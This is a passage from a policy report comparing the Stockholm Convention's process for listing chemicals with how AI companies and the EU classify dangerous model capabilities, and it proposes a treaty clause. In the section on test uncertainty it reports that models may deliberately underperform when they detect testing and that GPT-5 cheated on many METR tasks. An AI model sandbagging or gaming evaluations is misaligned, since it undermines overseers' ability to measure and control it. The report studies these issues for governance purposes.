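The opposite complaint is that the Committee recommends too few chemicals for the size of the market. Only a small fraction of the chemicals on sale have been assessed for risk, and world production is growing by about 3.5% a year, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Committee has made 22 successful recommendations in two decades, or about one a year. Because of the dioxin deferral, the 2027 COP will be the first since 2009 with no new pollutants to consider, as IISD noted.

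Comparing 22 with the whole market is unfair because most chemicals are not POPs, the treaty was never meant to assess them all, and several of the 22 are groups that cover many individual substances. A fairer measure would be the number of chemicals that have all four properties and are still waiting, but there is no agreed figure for that.

The short agenda of 2025 also suggests that the main delay comes before any government has collected the evidence and decided to nominate a chemical, so a faster Committee would do little to shorten it. Most proposals in the table took two to five years after passing screening, and there was no long queue behind them.

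The two complaints can both be true, though people sometimes present them as opposites. A treaty can list a few chemicals that don't deserve it while missing many that do. The remedies do conflict in one respect, because demanding better transport evidence would make reviews longer. Holding votes would not lengthen reviews, but it would shorten those like the reviews of the short-chain paraffins and the dioxins only if supporters had enough votes. It also would not change the standard of proof.

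### How exemptions make listings acceptable

A listing can also be much less than a full ban. In 2025 the COP accepted all three of the Committee's recommendations but added specific exemptions that the Committee had not recommended. It listed chlorpyrifos with many exemptions. Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions* described a worrying trend of countries forcing through continued uses.

Members and observers disagreed about this when the Committee met that autumn. Timo Seppälä of Finland said that several countries had started to review their uses of the chemicals only after the Committee had finished, and that some sectors, such as defence, had not supplied information. IPEN objected that governments had added many exemptions "just in case". A South African observer said it looked as though the COP had undone the Committee's work, and wanted applicants to show that they had assessed several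 alternatives. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon welcomed the COP's flexibility, because he thought the Committee had ignored some well-supported requests in 2024. The chair, Peter Dawson, said that parties were entitled to ask for more, but also that the Committee had had little time to review every use. These accounts, all reported in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, are compatible, because a late request may reflect a real need that nobody noticed in time, or an industry that saw no reason to come forward earlier.

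In another concession, the listing of medium-chain paraffins covers only mixtures that contain more than 3% of them by weight. Several members said this threshold was meant to make ratification easier. A 1,000-tonne batch of some other paraffin could therefore contain almost 30 tonnes of the listed group and fall outside the ban. Alaska Community Action on Toxics wants the threshold cut to 0.1%, which would reduce that amount to one tonne. The COP is due to review the threshold at its 2029 meeting.

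UV-328 differed because the COP had already listed it in 2023. In 2025 the COP reopened the listing and allowed UV-328 for a limited time in water-sealing tapes and adhesives for aircraft. IPEN (2025) had urged governments to refuse whatever the reason, calling the proposal unprecedented and a dangerous precedent. Giulia Carlini, an environmental lawyer, told Down To Earth during the talks that the proposal put the convention's credibility in question. Many delegates who accepted the change insisted that it could not set a precedent.

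The quantity is trivial, since 10,000 aircraft at 9 grams each would need 90 kilograms, and manufacturers used to make a thousand tonnes or more each year. Opponents feared that allowing an exemption after a listing would give other companies less reason to submit their data during the risk management evaluation, when the Committee could still check whether a use is necessary. The Committee did not get to check whether this use was necessary. When John Mumbo of Kenya asked whether members would discuss the new exemption, Dawson answered that the COP had given them no mandate to do so.

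Exemptions seem to depend much more on how hard a chemical is to give up than on doubts about its harm. The COP listed PFHxS with no exemptions, even though the direct evidence against it was thin. The case against PFOS was stronger, but PFOS was harder to replace, and the COP has given South Korea until June 2030 to stop using it in firefighting foam. The aircraft industry got its exemption for UV-328 without having to show that the chemical was less harmful than the Committee had found. Exemptions can still help indirectly when a government doubts the evidence, as they may have done with India and endosulfan, because the government will find it easier to accept a listing that requires little change.

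## How AI capabilities are classified when the evidence is incomplete

AI companies classify their own models, and the European Union has a legal rule for classifying them, but no treaty lists dangerous AI capabilities. Companies and the EU often have to decide before anyone knows exactly what a model can do.

These classifications depend on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires added safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets its own in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

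A threshold like this describes what people could do in the real world with a model's help. Testing that directly would mean letting novices try to build a weapon, so evaluators use substitutes such as exam questions, laboratory planning exercises and simulated computer networks.

### Why tests leave doubt

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. The testers may have written poor instructions, given the model too few tools or stopped it too early, and a more patient user might get a better result. The failure may also be due to chance. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 28% chance of failing twelve times in a row, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts should expect about ten successes.

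Models may also recognise that someone is testing them, and then behave better than usual or do badly on purpose. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. The review helped METR conclude that this was unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025*. METR also found through this review that GPT-5 had cheated on many tasks. In addition, it had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions meant to show whether the results could be misleading. These checks are useful, but only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing and the company's answers are accurate.

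Passing a test is also ambiguous, because a model might answer questions about growing viruses better than most virologists and still be unable to get a novice through months of laboratory work. These tests are more useful for ruling out a danger than for proving it exists, since a model that can't answer basic questions about a weapon won't be much help in building one.

A test no longer rules anything out once a model passes nearly every task in it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had reached that point by the summer of 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise found that these abilities were becoming harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from that November.

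### Claude Opus 4: safeguards before a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. In an announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the company called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not determined whether the model had passed the ASL-3 threshold, which concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because models' knowledge of these weapons kept improving, the company could not clearly rule out the danger the way it had for every previous model. It did rule out a need for the next level, ASL-4.

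Under the policy in force at the time, the stricter standard, ASL-3, applied to a model that had reached a threshold and to one that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. The burden of proof was therefore on Anthropic, which had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold before using weaker safeguards. Anthropic presented its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 as voluntary, saying the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". But if it couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, the policy seems to have required ASL-3.

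The safeguards included software that monitors conversations and blocks a narrow class of weapons information, and more than 100 controls against theft of the model. They used some extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had started building the safeguards before it needed them. This probably made caution much easier. A company with no safeguards ready would have had to delay its release or find a reason to believe the model was safe.

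A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one, like Opus 4, that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Both get the same safeguards, but Anthropic could later remove or adjust Opus 4's if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

A strict classification also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous material, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months.

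### ChatGPT agent: no "definitive evidence"

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product the company rated High for biological risk. In the system card, a safety document published with the release, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

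The agent did about as well as earlier OpenAI models such as o3 on the company's tests of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had not rated those models High. The agent's High rating must therefore have reflected something besides its scores, perhaps its extra tools or a change in how much doubt the company would accept.

*Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. The praise seems deserved, but OpenAI's wording reveals very little about how strong the evidence was. A company could truthfully say it lacked definitive evidence whether it put the probability of danger at 5% or 95%. OpenAI then used almost the same sentence for GPT-5. Anyone comparing the two documents would learn that the safeguards were on in both cases, but not whether the danger had grown.

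### Anthropic's AI research threshold: met by expectation

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The fear is that better models will speed up research, which will produce better models sooner, until people can no longer follow or control the process. A single model could meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

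A doubling of the pace of progress can also meet the threshold, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compares Anthropic's statements over several months, reports that this route applies should the company "observe or expect" the doubling. Some of those statements come from its S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

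| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Progress is faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | S-1 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
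| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

The last two positions are compatible because the system card is about one model and the amendment is about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic said its determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones.

Letting expectations count makes sense because test scores lag behind research. By the time they show faster progress, the work that caused it is already over. Anthropic had acknowledged on 2 November that it had missed an acceleration in this way before. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

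#### What METR could and could not confirm

METR had published two assessments five days earlier, after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

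Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the recent improvement look bigger than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The threshold of 2 is near the middle of METR's range, so these figures cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The choice of baseline adds more doubt, because the policy's baseline is partly the fastest extended progress that Anthropic had observed without significant help from AI. If that progress was 1.3 times as fast as the average for METR's baseline period, then progress at twice the average is only about 1.5 times the fastest earlier rate.

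People with similar information also disagreed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) disagreed, concluding from the public version that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

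The public cannot resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate for a threshold about acceleration, but the redactions leave readers with the weaker part of the evidence.

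The August risk report shows how much can be lost this way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic conceded the true factor might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. "Less than a factor of 2" described that number accurately, but readers could not tell how close it was to 2. METR (2026) had already criticised the previous report, from February, for relying on a staff survey that offered little evidence about the overall risk.

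With this much uncertainty, declaring the threshold met was probably the right decision, and a fairly easy one because it did not commit Anthropic to stop or slow its research. The company plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for security threats, test its models more thoroughly and publish further reports. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but will not commit to following them alone. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. A voluntary policy does not prevent this, because the company that writes the threshold also applies it and can amend it.

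### GPT-6 Astra: from absent to reliable in months

The evidence is much stronger for the hacking abilities of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested them on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High, when it released the model in September.

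EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so luck is an unlikely explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's result.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
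|---|---|
| April | The institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it has not yet released |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and states that it meets the Critical threshold |
| 1 December | The institute reports that both Astra models reliably break into Zero Energy |

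The best result the institute had reported went from a first success against a weak network to reliable success against a hardened one in under eight months, less than the usual gap between two meetings of the POPs Review Committee. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

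OpenAI's precautionary stage was also short. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI based its August announcement on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite finding 27 days later. The institute's report on Zero Energy came almost three months after the release. If OpenAI had waited for that report to strengthen its safeguards, the public would have been using the model without the stronger safeguards.

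Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Switching off the safeguards makes sense for measuring ability, but it means the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do. The lack of defenders matters more for the rating, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Zero Energy is also only one system, so the test didn't show whether the models could do this across many.

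*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports more mixed results. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of Irregular's Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the Elite ones. Together, the two evaluations leave very little doubt that the models can carry out a serious attack on their own, though it is unclear how they would do against active defenders.

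### The EU's compute presumption

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Developers can calculate this number before they run any tests on the model.

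A common estimate of training compute is

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable values inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens it comes to 1.02 × 10^25, and the presumption applies.

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once it knows the model will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If it cannot show this, the Commission rejects the argument and the classification stands. The burden of proof is on the provider, as it was under Anthropic's rule for Opus 4, but here a regulator judges the argument. For a model below the threshold,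 the Commission has to make the case itself. It can designate one using criteria such as test results and number of users, and a warning from a panel of scientists can prompt it to do so.

Under the presumption, a missing or badly run test can't hold up the classification, but compute is only a rough guide to ability. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years, well below the threshold. The Commission can amend the threshold, but only after someone notices the change. Compute also doesn't show which danger a model poses. Two models above the threshold, one skilled at hacking and the other at translation, are classified the same way unless the translation model's provider rebuts the presumption.

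Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The rule covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, but does not apply to models offered only outside the EU.

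## Whether a lack-of-certainty clause would suit an AI capability schedule

A company's policy covers only its own models, and the EU's rule covers only models offered in the EU. A capability schedule, a treaty annex that lists AI abilities and attaches international controls to them, could cover developers in every country that joined. No such schedule exists. The only binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention. It applies to AI systems in general and does not single out dangerous capabilities, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

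### What others have proposed

The most detailed draft treaties limit computing power rather than capabilities. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning systems that take more than 10^24 operations to develop and regulating those above 10^21. Governments would review these thresholds at least once a year, and each state could add its own rules on dangerous capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also bans training above 10^24 operations and requires inspectors' approval above 10^22. It uses compute limits as a second choice to capability limits because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

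Campaigners for AI "red lines" want a list. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, calls for a treaty with "a clear list of prohibitions", a way to verify compliance and an independent oversight body. Its examples include AI that can attack well-defended infrastructure by itself and AI that can copy itself without permission. The organisers leave the exact definitions to scientists and diplomats. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international dialogues on AI safety, offers a similar list, with plans to extend it at later meetings.

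A schedule could also be part of a broader treaty. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention with a wide scope and specific obligations on matters where states already agree.

Most of these ideas draw on a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers borrowing from nuclear arms control, the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, and civil aviation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses aviation and shipping as models for common standards and continuous oversight. The closest match to a capability schedule is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into schedules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes it as a model because many of those ingredients also have civilian uses.

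Proposals for governing AI seem to have overlooked the Stockholm Convention. It is not among the eight treaties and treaty systems that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys, or among the precedents that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites. The comparisons below between POPs and AI models, and the draft clause, are therefore this report's own.

### The argument from analogy

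The case for borrowing the lack-of-certainty clause goes roughly like this:

1. A dangerous AI capability can do harm across borders.
2. Waiting for proof is costly, because some of the harm can't be undone.
3. A staged review limits the damage when experts make a mistake.
4. Experts can judge from incomplete evidence how likely harm is.
5. So a lack of full certainty should not stop a capability from going forward for control.

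Hacking and biological weapons can clearly cause harm across borders. For example, someone in one country can use a model running in a second to attack a hospital in a third. The case for cross-border harm is weaker when a government uses AI to watch its own citizens, which the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also proposes prohibiting. A schedule that copied the Stockholm Convention's focus on transport would probably have to leave out this kind of surveillance.

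The harm that waiting could cause depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can copy them and nobody can get every copy back. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off later, so waiting risks only the harm done in the meantime. Evidence also arrives much faster for AI models than for chemicals. When no release of weights is near, a committee may do better to wait a month and run another test.

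The analogy is weakest on staged review. A mistaken finding under Article 8 leads first to another study, which does little harm. An AI schedule with the same stages would take years, which is too slow. A schedule that imposed safeguards immediately would be fast enough, but a mistaken finding would then impose a heavy and unnecessary burden. The argument that a low standard of proof is acceptable because mistakes do little harm therefore weakens as the procedure gets faster.

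POPs Review Committee members could use their expert judgement to compare a new chemical with pollutants that scientists had followed for decades. AI experts have no similar collection of past models known to have caused disasters. People with access to much the same data disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers were also divided on whether red lines would work. One warned that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the risk behind it. For example, it is easy to check whether a model can break into a particular simulated network, but a developer could train the model to fail that one test. Experts can probably judge a model's hacking ability fairly well, but they are probably much worse at judging a novice's chances of making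 a weapon with its help.

The argument is therefore strongest when a developer is about to release the weights of a model with a measurable, cross-border capability, and much weaker as a general rule for AI.

### How far the chemical criteria carry over

Released weights do not break down, so they are in a sense more persistent than any chemical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that nobody can stop people from using openly released models, and instead caps further training of existing models at 10^23 operations. A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest the draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that many in about ten weeks. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less computation than the cap allows.

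But a half-life is a property of the molecule, whereas whether a model can be recalled depends on a decision by its developer. A model can also become less dangerous while its weights still exist. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in today's software will be less useful to attackers once companies have fixed those flaws.

Transport is easier to show for AI models than for chemicals. A model file can cross a border in minutes, so a committee would not face an argument like the one over UV-328 and drifting plastic. A copied model is also as capable as the original, whereas chlorpyrifos reached the Arctic only in tiny amounts. But the copy does no harm unless someone has the computers to run it and a reason to misuse it, so the committee would have to ask who could use the model rather than whether it travels.

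Local sources complicate screening for AI, as they did for chemicals. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a country will soon have an equally capable model of its own, keeping the foreign one out only delays the danger by about seven months. That delay may still be valuable if people use it to strengthen their defences.

Read-across can also be applied to AI models. If a developer's small model can do something, a larger one trained in the same way almost certainly can too. But the model that worries a committee will usually be the newest and most capable, so members would be extrapolating, as they were with the 21-carbon acids. Anyone who had inferred GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been badly wrong. Related models are better evidence that a capability is present than that it is absent. Comparing models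 from different companies is harder because companies keep their training methods secret.

Bioaccumulation has no good counterpart in AI. Users can make a model more capable after its release by giving it better tools, but this only loosely resembles bioaccumulation and would not help anyone write a criterion.

### What is different about AI

PFOS stayed equally persistent throughout its review, but AI models change within months. A schedule that listed models by name would be out of date before it took effect, so it would have to list capabilities instead, much as the PFHxS listing covers compounds that nobody has made yet. The committee would decide once whether a capability is dangerous, and testers would then check each new model for it.

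Developers also control much of the evidence. Outside researchers can buy a pesticide or collect Arctic snow, but they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. The POPs Review Committee has faced a milder version of this problem. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, its Chinese member, Xuezhi Xiao, said in 2025 that national policies sometimes made it hard to get information from a chemical's users. Such difficulty would be routine with AI, and a rule that put the whole burden of proof on a listing's supporters would reward developers for withholding results.

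Dangerous capabilities are often useful too. An exemption for chlorpyrifos can name a crop and a pest, but no wording can separate finding software flaws to fix them from finding them to attack. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly to alternatives being available. A security team has no alternative tool that finds flaws but is useless to attackers. Controlling who can use a model that finds flaws, and with what safeguards, therefore makes more sense than banning it.

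Of the differences between chemicals and AI models, only the speed of testing makes a committee's job easier. Members who doubted the case against chlorpyrifos waited a year and received mostly old measurements, whereas testers can often try a model on a new task within days. A committee could ask doubtful members what test result would change their minds, then have the test run before the deadline.

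### A model clause

The draft below assumes that listing a capability would oblige parties to require safeguards for any model that has it, including checks on who uses the model, protection against theft, and a ban on releasing the weights publicly.

> 1. The Committee shall provisionally list a capability if it finds at least a 20% probability that a model has it, or will have it within six months, and that it would enable someone to cause severe harm in more than one country. The Committee shall not refuse for lack of full scientific certainty.
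> 2. The nominating party shall make the initial case. If a developer withholds test results or access that the Committee requests, the Committee may presume that the missing evidence would support listing.
> 3. The Committee shall decide within 45 days. It may extend this period once, by up to 30 days, to obtain a named test result.
> 4. If members have not reached consensus by the deadline, they shall vote. A provisional listing requires two thirds of the members present and voting.
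> 5. A provisional listing binds all parties 15 days after the decision. It expires 180 days later, or sooner if the Committee finds that the probability has fallen below 20%. The parties may confirm it by a three-quarters majority if they find that the capability more likely than not fits the description in paragraph 1.
> 6. The Committee shall review each confirmed listing every year. The listing expires after two years unless the parties renew it by the same majority.

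The 20% figure comes from the threshold formula, with invented costs. Suppose 180 days of unnecessary safeguards would cost developers and users $200 million. Suppose also 
 that releasing a capable model without safeguards carries a 2% chance of a $40 billion attack, an expected loss of $800 million. The threshold is then 200 / (200 + 800), or 20%. Two years of safeguards would cost about four times as much, which would raise the threshold to 50% if the expected loss stayed the same.

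If the capability could instead cause a pandemic with $4 trillion in damage, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 0.25%, so a real schedule would probably need a separate, much lower threshold for the worst cases.

Each feature responds to something in the chemical record:

| Feature | Experience with chemicals |
|---|---|
| A stated probability | Members argued over chlorpyrifos and the brominated dioxins without agreeing how probable "likely" is |
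| A presumption when evidence is withheld | Some sectors, such as defence, did not supply information on their uses in time for the Committee's review |
| A deadline with one extension | Short-chain chlorinated paraffins spent nine years at the risk profile stage |
| An automatic vote | Votes got endosulfan through despite India's opposition; nobody called one on the dioxins, and they stalled |
| Provisional listing | The Committee let endosulfan proceed in 2009 while it gathered more health data, but would not do the same for the dioxins in 2025 |
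| Expiry and review | Exemptions normally lapse after five years, but Article 8 has no procedure for removing a chemical |

The record best supports the deadline and the vote. Provisional listing has the least support, because the endosulfan decision led only to further study and restricted nobody. A closer precedent is the emergency power in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The head of its technical body could change the limits on training at once, but only for 30 days. The United States or China could then veto an extension, which would let either country end a measure that affected one of its own companies. In another version of the treaty, Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the governing council can change how such limits are defined.

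### One capability under both wordings

Suppose a government nominates the ability to take over a power grid's controls without human help. Model A, which its developer runs on its own computers, has succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts on an undefended simulated grid. The previous model failed all 20. The developer plans to release the weights of a larger version, Model B, in 150 days. No outsider has tested Model B.

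The typical committee member sees a 70% chance that Model B is at least as good at this as Model A, and a 50% chance that success in the simulation would carry over to a real, defended grid. The chance that both are true is 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%. Of the 31 members, 22 want to go ahead and 9 do not.

Under the Stockholm wording, the nine can argue that 35% is not "likely", so the lack-of-certainty clause does not apply. Supporters can answer with the broad reading, and they would win a vote with 71%. But if members insist on consensus, they will defer the decision until the next annual meeting, about seven months after the weights are released. Even a vote on the first day would only start a study of control measures. UV-328 had one of the quickest reviews, yet about four years passed between screening and a binding listing.

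Under the model clause, 35% is enough. The committee votes on day 45 and the listing takes effect on day 60, three months before the planned release. Testers then run 40 trials of Model B against a simulated grid with active defenders.

If Model B succeeds in, say, 12 of the 40 runs, the parties have good grounds to confirm the listing. If it fails every time, it probably lacks the ability. A model that could succeed even 10% of the time would have only a 1.5% chance of failing all 40 runs. With a further 5% chance that a capable model would fail on purpose, the probability that Model B has the ability drops from 35% to about 3%. The committee can then lift the listing before day 150, and the developer can release the weights on schedule.

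| | Stockholm wording | Model clause |
|---|---|---|
| Is 35% enough? | Disputed | Yes |
| Effect of nine objectors | A year's deferral, if members insist on consensus | None, since 22 votes are enough |
| First binding controls | After about four years | Day 60 |
| What happens on day 150 | The developer releases the weights | The developer releases them only if the committee has lifted the listing |

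With the costs assumed earlier, listing at 35% has an expected cost of $130 million (0.65 × $200 million), and not listing has an expected cost of $280 million (0.35 × $800 million). The model clause gives the better result here, mostly because it is faster. A Stockholm-style committee that read "likely" broadly and voted at once would still act years too late.

Small changes to the example would remove the advantage. With 20 members in favour and 11 against, the vote would fail under either wording. The developer could also bring the release forward to day 50, before the listing took effect, and the nomination might prompt it to do so. Freezing releases from the day of nomination would prevent that, but it would also let any government delay a competitor's model for weeks with a weak case.

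### The case against the clause

A 20% standard will produce many mistaken listings. If every case were exactly at the threshold, four out of five listings would be unnecessary. Some researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* feared that premature red lines would hold back beneficial work. Governments may also be slow to give up a power.

Automatic expiry, the obvious alternative, has its own drawbacks. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to end can spend the time preparing to expand, and that lobbyists can organise around a fixed date. Just over a quarter of the parties voting could also end a justified listing. This matters most for model weights, because a single day without controls is long enough to publish them. A better rule might let controls on company-run models expire automatically but keep the ban on releasing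 weights until a vote lifts it.

Political capture is a greater danger for AI than for chemicals. Factories in many countries may make a flame retardant, while a few companies in very few countries build the most capable models. Governments could use a listing to hold back a single rival, and the tests could expose that rival's trade secrets. A two-thirds vote gives limited protection if most members come from countries with no leading developer, since those countries' companies would lose little.

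One remedy would be to make members publish their probability estimates. Test results often arrive within months, so anyone could check whether a member kept giving high estimates for foreign models and low ones for domestic models. This would have been difficult for chemicals, where decisive evidence may take decades or never come. Publishing estimates would discourage bias, though it wouldn't stop a government willing to look biased. It also wouldn't address Finke's concern that governments may resent an expert council's authority because they disagree with it about which risks matter.

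The hardest objection to answer is that states would stay out. The United States never ratified the Stockholm Convention, and China has to ratify each new listing before it applies there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives both countries a veto and treats their membership as essential. Neither seems likely to accept a clause that could bind it within 60 days without its consent. An opt-out would make joining easier, but the government most likely to opt out is the one whose company is about to release the model.

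A right to withdraw causes a similar problem. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how quickly a rival country could build a large data centre. In the example above, a government that gave notice on day 45 would be free on day 165, so the treaty would delay the release of Model B by only 15 days.

Members could put pressure on countries that stay out by denying them AI chips, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes. This would be much harsher than Stockholm's trade rules for non-parties. It could work against a country that depends on imported chips, but not against the countries that control the supply.

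A more modest option is to keep the deadline, the vote and the published probability but make the finding non-binding. Governments could probably agree to this sooner. A finding on day 45 that a model has a 35% chance of being able to take over a power grid would give grid operators more than three months to prepare, and might lead customers and insurers to press the developer for safeguards. It would not stop a developer determined to publish the weights.
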